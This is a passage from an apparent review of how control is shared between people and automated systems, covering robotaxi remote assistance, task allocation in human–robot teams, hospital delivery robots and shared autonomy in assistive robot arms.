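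Miller and Parasuraman favoured adaptable automation, which the user adjusts, over adaptive automation, which adjusts itself. They argued that adaptable automation can improve awareness of the situation, balance workload and raise performance. Experiments with a computer game give this view some support. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005), Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues had people supervise up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. The players directed their robots with plays, waypoints or both, and the researchers concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. But the experiments compared ways of giving commands and did not compare adaptable with adaptive automation, so they are stronger evidence for plays than against adaptive automation.

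Some evidence also supports adaptive automation. *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, reviews studies in which a robot deliberately used less autonomy than it was capable of, in order to draw an inattentive operator back in. This increased the operator's awareness of the situation in space and other settings with long communication delays. Giving the robot less to do when the operator has lost track of it can conflict with another reasonable rule, which is to give the robot more to do when she is overloaded, because both can be true of her at once.

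Smith and colleagues also interviewed five professionals from the space industry, most of them now managers or executives. The interviewees expected future operators to set objectives and let the spacecraft carry them out, with an alert if something failed. They were less sure that human intervention always helps. One company had let people abort an autonomous operation so that customers would trust it, but an interviewee said that an abort at the wrong moment could put the whole operation at greater risk. Five interviews can illustrate how companies make such decisions, but they can't establish the results.

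### Remote driving and remote assistance

When a driverless car gets stuck on a public road, someone outside it has to help, so the level of detail in that person's commands matters in practice. In remote driving, the person steers, accelerates and brakes, usually with a wheel, pedals and several screens. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or proposes a path, and the car drives itself.

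Remote driving has the same delay and restricted view as telepresence. *You, Me, and the AV*, by Tener, Lanir and Boker, also lists missing physical sensations and mental load among its difficulties. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on the American industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about four metres in that time. A remote assistant who picks a lane can tolerate the same delay more easily, because the car itself brakes if a child runs out.

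The report drew on replies to letters that Markey had sent to seven companies, which show how much control the companies give remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its staff can give a truck information or advice but can't drive it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's agents can suggest or approve choices outside a vehicle's usual driving behaviour. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour, but an operator can start only when the car is stationary. At that top speed, the car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

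*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) presents a tablet interface for remote assistance. The operator sees the car from behind and above, as in a driving game, with the obstacle circled in red. A short menu next to this view lists commands that suit the situation, such as "Bypass from Left" for a fallen branch. The operator can also draw a route on a map, or correct what the software has detected by marking an object as free space. A status bar shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control, and a button lets the operator switch to a wheel and pedals.

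Fourteen people tried it. Twelve had extensive experience of operating uncrewed ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and the other two had developed such systems. In video calls of about 90 minutes, they worked through three situations: a police roadblock, a busy junction and a static obstacle. The prototype was a set of 175 linked screens made from pictures of a simulation, so participants clicked through the drive and never saw a car respond live.

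Thirteen of the fourteen participants thought that guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable, though four of the thirteen said it depended on the situation. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. The fourteenth thought it could work only if every vehicle on the road were autonomous. At the busy junction, four participants wanted the wheel and pedals, and one of them said a motorcycle might appear and she would want to swerve at once. The command "Progress Slowly" confused people, who couldn't tell whether the car would creep forward a fixed distance or keep going. One participant said she felt less in control with commands than with a wheel.

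The interface scored 2.78 overall on the questionnaire, where 1 is best and 7 worst, close to the average of 2.82 from 21 earlier studies of other systems. It did slightly worse than average on the quality of its information (3.46 against 3.02) and of the interface itself (2.71 against 2.49). With so few participants, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.3, so none of these comparisons means much.

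Nobody in the study solved the same situations with a wheel and pedals, so it does not show whether commands are faster or safer. Tener and Lanir say it is unclear how much time a command saves the operator, if any, because she still has to watch until the car has carried it out. She could perhaps help a second car while she waits. They also propose that, when the operator and the car disagree, she should be able to overrule it if a logical constraint holds it back, such as a solid line it may not cross to get round an animal, but not if a physical obstacle does, such as a wall. However, the car may be unable to tell which it is facing, since it may have asked for help because it could not distinguish a shadow from an object.

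### A request from a Waymo car

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published more than most about how remote assistance works in service. Its *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks with unusually arranged cones. The car's software sends a remote agent a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software may send such a question even when it could confidently proceed without an answer.

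The system matches the request with a free agent whose training covers that type of question. Before replying, she can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the sensors have detected. She usually just answers the question, but she can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, draw a suggested path.

This takes seconds, and the software keeps driving in the meantime. Waymo says the software settles the vast majority of its questions before an agent has answered. When advice arrives in time, the software compares it with current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. In one case Waymo filmed, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Afterwards the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. If the first car remains stuck,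 a roadside crew fetches it.

Letting the car make the final decision protects well against a bad path, because its sensors can detect obstacles. It probably protects less well against a wrong answer to a factual question, because the software requests help when it can't determine the fact reliably. In one such case, cited by Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

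Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gives over 400,000 rides a week. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between a car and an agent centre is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A senior team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions, towing and the police. Its one tool that comes close to remote driving moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

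Without remote drivers, someone on the spot sometimes has to move the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car. While in contact with the company, he needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and take the car to a parking garage.

The staffing figures work out to one agent for every 43 cars, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. The workload depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. If every ride produced one request and each took 30 seconds, an agent would be busy for 17 minutes of every hour. That would leave plenty of spare time, as long as the requests did not all come at once.

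### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases it sends an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits at the junction for the answer.

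For several hours this caused no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported videos of cars in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which is a stop of at least two minutes by a car that can't proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car later drove on by itself, and staff or others had to move the rest manually. Waymo objects that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and that not all of them happened at dark signals. The company says its cars also got through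 more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings went well, although a single stopped car can block a lane.

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents can together answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, the cars get prompt replies. At 50, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes for a reply. Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars because the cars normally run into trouble at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Stationary cars then hold up others. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistance system treats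 each car as a separate case.

The power cut also complicates Waymo's description of its agents as advisers. A car that waits for an agent's approval before entering a junction is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A level 6 car would proceed as at any four-way stop unless an agent objected within, say, 20 seconds. That would have kept traffic moving, but a car that had misread the junction would have driven into it. Waiting is safer when one car has trouble with a junction on a normal day, but it is a poor default when hundreds of cars are waiting and most of them have read their junctions correctly.

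Waymo has kept the individual confirmations but is trying to make them rarer. Staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In effect, one person's decision about a district replaces the hundreds that agents previously made about junctions.

### The passenger's share

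The passenger has the least say in how a problem is handled, despite being closest to it. She chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but a Level 4 vehicle may delay stopping until it finds a suitable place. If a trip is interrupted, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, but they may get out if they think that is best. A support team contacts them, and they can also call the team from the car's screen or the app.

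A passenger can't answer the car's questions, even if she can see a police officer waving it through. Tener and Lanir suggest that passengers might help by describing what the cameras miss, or by getting out to move a branch. A passenger's reply would also avoid the delay of a remote connection. But a passenger may be a child, ill or drunk, so the software would need a way to decide which passengers' answers to accept.

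The car could also let her choose a gentler or brisker driving style. This setting would be a policy in Miller's sense, because it would change how the car weighs comfort against arrival time and leave each manoeuvre to the software. The designer would have to fix some of the weights in advance. A passenger late for a flight could reasonably ask for quicker acceleration, but not for less room around cyclists, who have no say in the setting.

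## Who assigns the work when people and robots share a workspace

A robot's plan can change the job of a person working beside it, whereas a robotaxi's decisions don't change its passenger's tasks because she has no work to do during the ride. Suppose a factory worker and a robot arm assemble pumps at the same bench. If the scheduling software assigns the screws to the arm and leaves the cables to the worker, it determines her work as well as the arm's.

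For the work at that bench, someone or something has to decide who does each task (allocation), what order the tasks go in (sequencing), and who acts first when either of them could (initiative). Initiative includes, for example, whether the arm picks up the next part by itself or waits until she asks for it.

A designer can fix either the allocation of tasks or their order and leave the other open. *Implementation and Evaluation of Dynamic Task Allocation for Human–Robot Collaboration in Assembly* describes a mode that fixes both. The person always builds the bottom plate and the robot always builds the top one, in a set sequence, and the two jobs differ in length because the bottom plate needs extra screws. With the same bench, a designer could instead let the worker choose her own order or hand some of the screws to the robot. Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023) report in *An Empirical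 Study on Workers’ Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* that current assembly systems use fixed allocation, while human factors researchers work on flexible allocation.

### A Lego team with a robot co-leader

In the best-known experiment on this question, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues at MIT varied how much say people had in assigning the work (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, 2015). Each of 24 participants led a team of three that assembled a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The other two members were a PR2 (a two-armed robot on wheels) and an experimenter who played a human assistant.

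Every kit needed fetching and building, which made 16 jobs. To fetch a kit, a team member went to one of two inspection stations, checked the parts and carried the kit to the building area. The robot could only fetch, and took 120 seconds per kit, much longer than most people. Only one team member could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

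Each participant worked under three arrangements:

- With manual allocation, she wrote down who would do each of the 16 jobs.
- With partial allocation, she chose only her own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- With robot allocation, the robot assigned everything.

The robot decided the order of the jobs under all three arrangements, and each person got a text message when it was time to start the next one. So even with manual allocation, a participant decided only who did each job.

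The robot planned with a scheduling program called Tercio. The goal was to make the largest workload in the team as small as possible. If *C*ᵢⱼ is the time that member *i* needs for job *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 when that member gets the job and 0 otherwise, the problem is to find the allocation *A* that gives

min over *A* of max over *i* of Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ*A*ᵢⱼ,

subject to the rules about stations and deadlines. Suppose three kits need fetching, and the participant takes 60 seconds for each. If she fetches all three because she is faster than the robot, the work takes 180 seconds. If she leaves one to the robot, both finish after 120. A slow helper is still worth using, which is easy to overlook with a pencil in hand and 16 jobs to assign. Tercio tried 25 allocations, put each into a workable order and kept the best schedule.

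| Average time in seconds | Manual | Partial | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 315 | 108 | 30 |
| Assembly | 582 | 564 | 520 |
| Both together | 897 | 672 | 550 |

Robot allocation saved 347 seconds compared with manual allocation, 285 of them in planning. The planning savings are weak evidence about robots in general, because the robot's planning time was fixed at 30 seconds for every run, and the participants planned on paper and did each kind of planning only once.

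The saving in assembly time is more interesting but less certain. The published p-values for robot allocation (0.01 against partial and 0.02 against manual) match one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would give about 0.03 and 0.04. Practice mattered about as much as the arrangement, since the third run took 66 seconds less than the first on average. Gombolay and his co-authors balanced the order of the arrangements across participants, so practice does not explain the differences between them. But the effect of practice suggests that people who planned every day might close part of the gap.

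Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it allocated everything, and least willing if they had to plan for the whole team. They gave these answers without knowing their times. One called planning for three "a headache", and another was glad that the leader's ego could no longer influence the schedule. The researchers had expected participants to like partial allocation best, then full control, then robot allocation.

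Some participants disagreed. One who preferred manual allocation wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Another wanted to pick their own jobs because some were more fun, even if the team took slightly longer. A few suggested that the robot assign the jobs but a person be able to override it when bored or overwhelmed, an option the experiment did not include.

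Participants also gave themselves more work than the robot gave them, by 12 per cent with partial allocation and 11 per cent with manual allocation. Gombolay and colleagues link this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take and overestimate how long others need. But participants who allocated work had a list of everyone's times, so misjudged durations are probably not the whole explanation. They may have wanted to do their fair share, or thought it wasteful to use a robot slower than they were.

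### The same team with a human co-leader

To test whether the robot itself mattered, the researchers repeated the experiment with a human co-leader in its place. This person took the same 120 seconds to fetch a kit and pretended to work out the schedule with pen and paper, while an experimenter ran Tercio. Planning times followed the same pattern, at 220, 106 and 30 seconds.

Participants strongly preferred to hand over all the planning only when the planner was a robot. With a human co-leader, who allocated the work significantly affected answers to only two questions, about satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. On both, participants rated full allocation by the co-leader highest and partial allocation lowest.

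Participants felt that the human co-leader liked and appreciated them, and reported more mutual trust and respect, so a greater liking for the robot does not explain this result. With partial allocation, participants with a human co-leader gave themselves about 11 per cent less work than the program would have, whereas those with a robot co-leader took on about 12 per cent more. People seem to have been more willing to leave work to a person than to an equally slow robot.

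Gombolay and his co-authors conclude that authority improves people's opinion of a robot more than their opinion of a human teammate. Their test does not quite establish this. For each question, they calculated the range between each participant's highest and lowest ratings across the three arrangements. They then paired everyone who had worked with the robot with everyone who had worked with the human and checked whose range was wider. A rating that fell when the robot took over would widen the range just as much as one that rose. The method also makes 576 pairs out of 48 people, and treating them as independent produces p-values that are far too small. Ratings of the robot probably did vary more, possibly because planning was the only thing this robot did better than a person.

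The paper recommends giving robots "as much autonomy as possible" to coordinate teams, but a Lego task is limited evidence for such a broad recommendation. The participants were students and young professionals who did not fear for their jobs, and each spent only one 90-minute session on the task. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for longer studies with manufacturing workers. They also cite research in which veteran operators sometimes planned better than an optimisation program, so the robot's advantage may not hold against experienced workers.

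### Experiments that favour choosing for oneself

Work psychologists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people manufacture goods with a robot in a laboratory. Either a support system allocated the tasks, the system allocated them but the participant could revise the allocation, or the participant allocated them alone. People who allocated the tasks themselves reported more autonomy and more control over the process, but also more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process appeared lower when participants had no influence over the allocation. They preferred to allocate the tasks themselves or at least to be able to adapt the allocation. When the system was involved, their satisfaction depended on how much they trusted it.

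In an earlier online experiment, 151 people only imagined working in a sweet factory, alongside a robot that could do all but one of the eight steps in making lollipops. The robot divided up the steps for some of them, management did so for others, and the rest chose for themselves. Everyone then read that the day's output was 10,000 lollipops. Those who had chosen were more satisfied with both the allocation and the output, although the output was the same for everyone and nobody had a target to compare it with.

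It made no detectable difference whether the robot or management decided. About 40 per cent of the robot group said the company had allocated the work. Their answer was reasonable, because someone at a company chooses what scheduling software should optimise, so a worker who resents a robot's schedule may be objecting to a manager's priorities.

Neither group consisted of factory workers, but some research has involved them. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* describes training in which 25 workers learned to share tasks with a cobot, a robot arm made to work close to people. They liked deciding who did which task, and they felt more competent and more in control when they could. Schmidbauer's *Adaptive Task Sharing between Humans and Collaborative Robots* (2022) explains the approach, in which software offers a worker several workable allocations instead of the one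 that minimises time or cost. The worker can then consider what she would like to learn, or which jobs strain her back.

In her thesis, *Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots* (2022), Schmidbauer reports that workers were more satisfied with the allocation when they used this method. She adds that the cheapest allocation depends on the batch size, so flexible allocation can also save money. These results come from the workers themselves, though Schmidbauer was assessing a method she had developed.

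### Why the results differ

The burden of planning explains only part of the disagreement. Gombolay's participants spent over a third of the total time planning when they had to allocate everything, and they had to keep track of three people's speeds. Dividing eight imaginary steps between oneself and a robot, with no time limit, is much easier. But in the Lego experiment, partial allocation took less than two minutes, and participants still liked it less than robot allocation. Tausch's participants wanted influence even though they found that choosing took more mental effort.

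The burden would also shrink in a real factory, where a plan can be reused. If a worker used the same manual plan for 20 runs, the 285 extra seconds of planning would come to about 14 seconds per run. Assembly would still take 62 seconds longer in each run, unless her plans improved with practice.

Variety matters more the longer someone does the job. A person who fetches kits for an hour and a half has little reason to mind who gets the dull tasks, but a worker who will spend the next three years at the same bench may mind a great deal. Schmidbauer argues that flexible allocation counteracts monotony because it gives workers a wider range of tasks. It is hard to tell whether workers value the variety or the right to choose it. An experiment could separate the two by giving some workers a varied schedule they did not choose.

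The researchers also measured different things. Gombolay and his co-authors asked mainly about the robot and the team, while Tausch and her co-authors asked about autonomy and the process. Asking participants who have just allocated the tasks whether they had autonomy is close to asking whether they noticed which condition they were in, so their satisfaction and preferences are better evidence. Measures of control also differ between studies. *Designing tasks in human-robot interaction*, which covers semi-automated assembly, notes that job control has several facets whose separate effects remain unclear.

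The biggest difference may be what people got in return for giving up control. Letting the robot plan made the team faster in the Lego experiment, but people gained nothing by giving up the choice in the lollipop experiment because the output never changed. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people care more about how smoothly the team works than about having authority, which would fit this explanation. However, their experiment changed both at once and gives the idea little direct support. They expected people to be less satisfied the longer they stood idle, but found almost no relationship (*r* = 0.125, p = 0.37).

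Workplace reports can also confuse handing over physical work with handing over decisions about that work. In some warehouses, robots from Kiva Systems bring items to the workers who pack them. Gombolay and his co-authors quote a CNN report that this makes the workplace more pleasant and removes mundane physical labour. A packer may be glad to stop walking the aisles but still want a say in what she packs.

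If people mainly dislike the work of planning, and not the power to decide, a designer could have the software produce several schedules of nearly equal length and let the worker pick one. The worker could then change the robot's plan in seconds, and even the worst choice would add little time. This would also suit the participants in both laboratories who wanted to adapt the system's allocation.

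### Who acts first

Tasks in the Lego experiment were assigned before the work began. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who used the term "prepackaged cooperation" for people agreeing on their parts and then doing them separately. Two flatmates might agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening. When they clean together, each also has to respond to what the other is doing, and they may have no plan for who does the next task.

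Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, studied this second situation. Eighteen people each sat across a table from a PR2 robot and arranged four or six objects on a tray with its help. The person and the robot each had their own area of the table and shared the middle. One object always started in the robot's area, so the robot had to make at least one move. The software tracked the state of the tray and predicted the next steps. It used these predictions in three ways, and every participant tried all three.

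| Kind of help | When the robot moves an object | Robot's share of the moves | Participants who liked it best | Participants who liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | When the person asks for help | About half | 4 | 3 |
| Reactive | When an expected step is late | About a quarter | 1 | 14 |
| Proactive | When it can do so without getting in the way | About half | 13 | 1 |

In a separate question with only two options, 12 of the 18 preferred to let the robot take the initiative, and 6 preferred to control its actions. Baraglia and colleagues concluded that people will give up the initiative to a proactive robot but would rather keep the initiative than work with a reactive robot.

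Speed does not explain this ranking. People can move objects much faster than a PR2, so the team was not much quicker when the robot did more of the work, and the proactive and reactive modes took about equally long. Help on request was the slowest because people waited to see what the robot would do, yet they rated the quality of the interaction about as highly as with proactive help. Those ratings seemed to rise with the number of moves the robot made. Participants called the reactive robot "lazy" and "hesitant". It probably could not avoid looking that way, since it could tell that someone needed help only once a step was overdue.

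Participants in the experiment had to log every step on a tablet, so they were often busy when the robot could usefully move something. This favoured a robot that acts without being asked. If people had no second task, the robot's moves might get in their way more often.

Baraglia and colleagues see their result as consistent with Gombolay's, but their proactive robot took over much less. It chose its own moves, worked around the person's, and never told anyone what to do. The robot in Gombolay's Lego study assigned people their jobs and told them when to start. Someone could therefore welcome a robot that starts work by itself and still object to one that assigns work to people. That would also reconcile Baraglia's findings with Tausch's.

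*Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) compares a robot that waited for an instruction before each supporting action with one that gradually learned when to help. People preferred the robot that decided for itself, and its behaviour was closer to what they expected, but they were also more afraid of it. A designer who asked only which robot they preferred would have missed this fear. *Robot initiative in a team learning task increases the rhythm of interaction* (Ivaldi, Anzalone and colleagues, 2014), a study with the humanoid robot iCub, found that robot initiative made the interaction faster but did not increase perceived engagement.

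### Robots that adjust to leaders and followers

Since a third of Baraglia's participants wanted control, no single default would have suited everyone. Jiang and Arkin (2015) describe the basic idea of mixed initiative as letting the team member who best knows how to achieve the goal take the lead. Choosing the leader by knowledge alone leaves out what people want. A worker who knows which part comes next may be happy to let the robot start, and a beginner may insist on leading because she wants to learn the job.

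Baraglia and colleagues suggest that a robot could become more proactive over time as it observes a user's preferences. To do so, its software has to infer from behaviour whether someone wants to lead or follow. Suppose half of all workers like to lead and reject 40 per cent of the robot's proposals, while the other half like to follow and reject 10 per cent. After two rejections in a row, the probability that the worker likes to lead is

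0.5 × 0.4² / (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1²) ≈ 94 per cent.

The calculation goes wrong if the proposals were bad. Suppose leaders reject 80 per cent of bad proposals and followers reject 70 per cent. After two rejections, the probability that the worker is a leader is only 57 per cent, because both groups usually reject bad proposals. Software that can't tell its good proposals from its bad ones may mistake an experienced worker's corrections for a wish to be in charge.

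A person's wishes can also change during a shift, as Gombolay's participants implied when they asked for an override for times when they felt bored or overwhelmed. A robot could take the lead when it infers that a worker is tired, but such adaptive automation carries the usual risk of mode confusion. Cila proposes that users set how readily a robot offers help. The worker at the pump bench could turn the setting down while she teaches an apprentice and turn it up again before the evening rush. Each change would take her a moment, but the robot would not have to infer how much help she wants.

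### One delivery robot, different wards

The setting can matter as much as the robot's behaviour. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital through ethnographic fieldwork (close observation of daily work). The Brookings report's contrast between contented maternity staff and frustrated surgical staff comes from their research. The robot, TUG, found its own way through corridors and lifts and announced its arrival. According to Bakadesuyo's blog post *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, staff on an oncology ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it could not tell whether it had come at a good time.

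Officially, the work was divided the same way everywhere, with the robot carrying things and people loading and unloading it. But the robot also controlled when it arrived, and each arrival gave somebody a task. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot explains that the post-natal ward had fewer critical situations and less need for multitasking. A member of the maintenance staff there did not have to transport patients and was always available to load the linen. On a busier ward, the same delivery would interrupt someone doing something more urgent. The wards differed in other ways too, so such fieldwork can't show how much of the annoyance came from the interruptions.

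Boinot concludes that designers should fit such a robot to the working culture of each unit rather than to the hospital as a whole. In a ward with frequent emergencies, that could mean letting nurses postpone a delivery or having the robot wait silently in an alcove until someone is free. With either change, the robot would still do the carrying, but staff would again decide when to deal with it.

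Somebody also has to look after the robots. Fieldwork in Danish hospitals, including a basement where robots haul heavy cargo among porters and kitchen staff, found that expectations had been too high and that robots could add to the staff's workload. One recommendation was to make clear which staff are responsible for the robots. Otherwise, the job is likely to fall to whoever is nearest when a robot stops.

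## When people prefer to keep control

In Gombolay's Lego experiment, participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it had done all the planning. People who need a robot arm to eat or pick up a glass are often less willing to hand over control, even when doing so would save them effort.

People also keep control for reasons other than speed. One is the risk of mistakes, which matter more when aiming a fork than when assigning Lego kits. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) review earlier research and report that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors. People may also want to get better at a task, or dislike how it looks when a robot acts for them. Control may also matter for its own sake. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) cite research that links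 a greater sense of control to better physical health and well-being in older adults, though this may be because healthy people have more under their control.

### Robot arms for reaching and eating

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, tested a wheelchair-mounted robot arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. Participants practised picking up and putting down objects for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group moved the arm manually with 18 buttons, and the other could start an automatic grasp with a single click. By the end, both groups took about the same time. The automatic mode required significantly less effort, but its users were not correspondingly more satisfied. According to Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, the average satisfaction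 score was higher for manual control.

Each participant used only one mode, so none could say which she preferred, and ten people in two groups are too few to settle the question. One possible explanation is that people are satisfied with a tool partly because they are getting better with it. The learning curves show that over the three weeks the manual group became markedly faster and needed fewer commands, while the automatic group mainly became more consistent. A one-day test would probably have made the automatic mode look better than it did after three weeks.

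Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied how much autonomy people with mobility impairments prefer in a robot that feeds them. Later papers summarise the result differently. According to Collier and colleagues, participants tended to prefer modes that took more effort but left them in greater control. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, say only that users did not uniformly prefer more autonomy, and that their preferences depended on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour suited the occasion. Both accounts imply that designers can't assume users will welcome more automation, but only Collier and colleagues' account suggests that people generally want less of it.

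However, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier work in which users preferred more help on difficult tasks, even though they had less control. Because feeding with a robot arm is difficult, the researchers expected people to prefer the more automated methods in their own feeding experiment.

One way to avoid the disagreement is to let users set the amount of help themselves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customise how a robot arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on a setting. But Collier and colleagues cite a study of this kind in which users chose settings that were not optimal for performance, even after trying the optimal one.

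### More help, less agency

Collier and colleagues measured how the extra help affects the sense of agency. Their 24 participants, recruited from a broad population, used a joystick to guide a robot's hand towards an object. The software blended each person's command with its own, using the weight α from Dragan and Srinivasa's formula. In one part of the experiment, participants reached for a small can of tomato paste several times, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, without being told which. As α rose, performance improved and the sense of agency fell.

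The experiment's design accounts for part of the improvement. The software always had the correct target and aimed straight at it, and the researchers measured performance by the length of the hand's path. At α = 1 the hand follows a straight line, the shortest possible path. So the experiment does not show what happens to agency or performance when the help is sometimes wrong.

The fall in agency is more informative, because participants always kept some control. Even at α = 1, the hand moved only while they used the joystick, which also set its speed. But they no longer decided where the hand went, and their sense of agency was lower.

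One explanation comes from the comparator model, a theory from cognitive science. People compare the result they expected from an action with what happens, and a noticeable mismatch weakens their sense of agency. Collier and her co-authors therefore propose tracking the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement. Suppose a user pushes the robot's hand in one direction and the software's command, equally strong, points 60° away. The hand then moves 14° away from her direction at α = 0.25, 30° at α = 0.5 and 46° at α = 0.75. If she was already aiming straight at the can, the angle is zero at any α.

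On this theory, help lowers agency only when it noticeably changes what the person was trying to do. That would fit the studies, also cited by Collier and colleagues, in which more automation increased the sense of agency. The angle is easy to compute while the robot moves, but it doesn't show whether a correction is welcome or annoying. Software designed only to keep the angle small could do so by never helping.

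Psychologists also measure agency indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. When people cause an event themselves, they tend to underestimate the delay between their action and its effect. Yang and colleagues used a questionnaire instead, noting that researchers have recently questioned whether such indirect measures predict how users fare.

### Four kinds of household robot

The survey was about robots that do household chores. Twenty-one people at an American university, aged 18 to 34 and mostly women, watched a video of a wheeled robot with an arm and read descriptions of four versions of it. For each version, they answered six questions about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision-making and responsibility. The agency rating was the average answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

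Yang and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the rating from features of the robot:

rating = 3.37 − 0.87*a* − 2.00*t* + 0.98*at* + 1.25*s*.

Here *a* is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, *t* is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and *s* is 1 if the participant trusts that third party. All are 0 otherwise. For someone without that trust, the formula gives these ratings:

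| Robot | Who determines its movements | Predicted agency |
|---|---|---|
| User-controlled | The user, by remote control | 3.4 |
| User-programmed | The robot, following the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The robot, following the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Remotely operated | A professional hired to do the chores | 1.4 |

Averaged over the two cases in each comparison, a third party lowers the rating by about 1.5 points and autonomy by about 0.4. Making the robot autonomous lowers the rating by 0.87 points when it takes over from the user, but barely changes it when a third party was already in charge (−0.87 + 0.98 = 0.11).

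Some of that pattern may come from the scale, because the lowest possible rating is 1 and a robot rated 1.4 can't score much lower. The descriptions also differed in more than autonomy and third parties. Participants read that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller if its behaviour didn't satisfy them. The fully autonomous robot had no such option and could start chores without a command. The option to take over may therefore explain part of the advantage that the researchers attribute to programming.

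Even so, a robot could plausibly act alone and still feel like the user's own. When she shows it how to water the plants, she makes the decisions in advance, much as a supervisor does with a policy in Miller's sense. The robot later does roughly what she expects, which, according to the comparator model, preserves her sense of agency. One participant liked being able to "teach it and test it". Another, asked about a robot that would play board games with a sick mother, wanted the one that "best represents me". This sense of agency could still mislead the user, because a robot taught on one set of plants may make choices she never demonstrated when it waters others.

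How much control people wanted also depended on the risk:

- For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the autonomous and user-programmed robots.
- For feeding the dog and playing games with the mother, the user-controlled robot was the most frequent first choice, and opinions split on the second.
- For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medicine after surgery, people overwhelmingly put the user-controlled robot first and the autonomous one last.

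Participants only imagined these situations, so they did not experience the effort of control, such as steering a robot to the medicine cabinet while recovering from an operation. Some did rank the user-controlled robot lower because they doubted they could handle it. A parent operating a robot from the office would also face the delay and narrow view that trouble telepresence operators, so the user-controlled robot may feel safest for the allergic child without being the safest.

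### Remote staff inside the home

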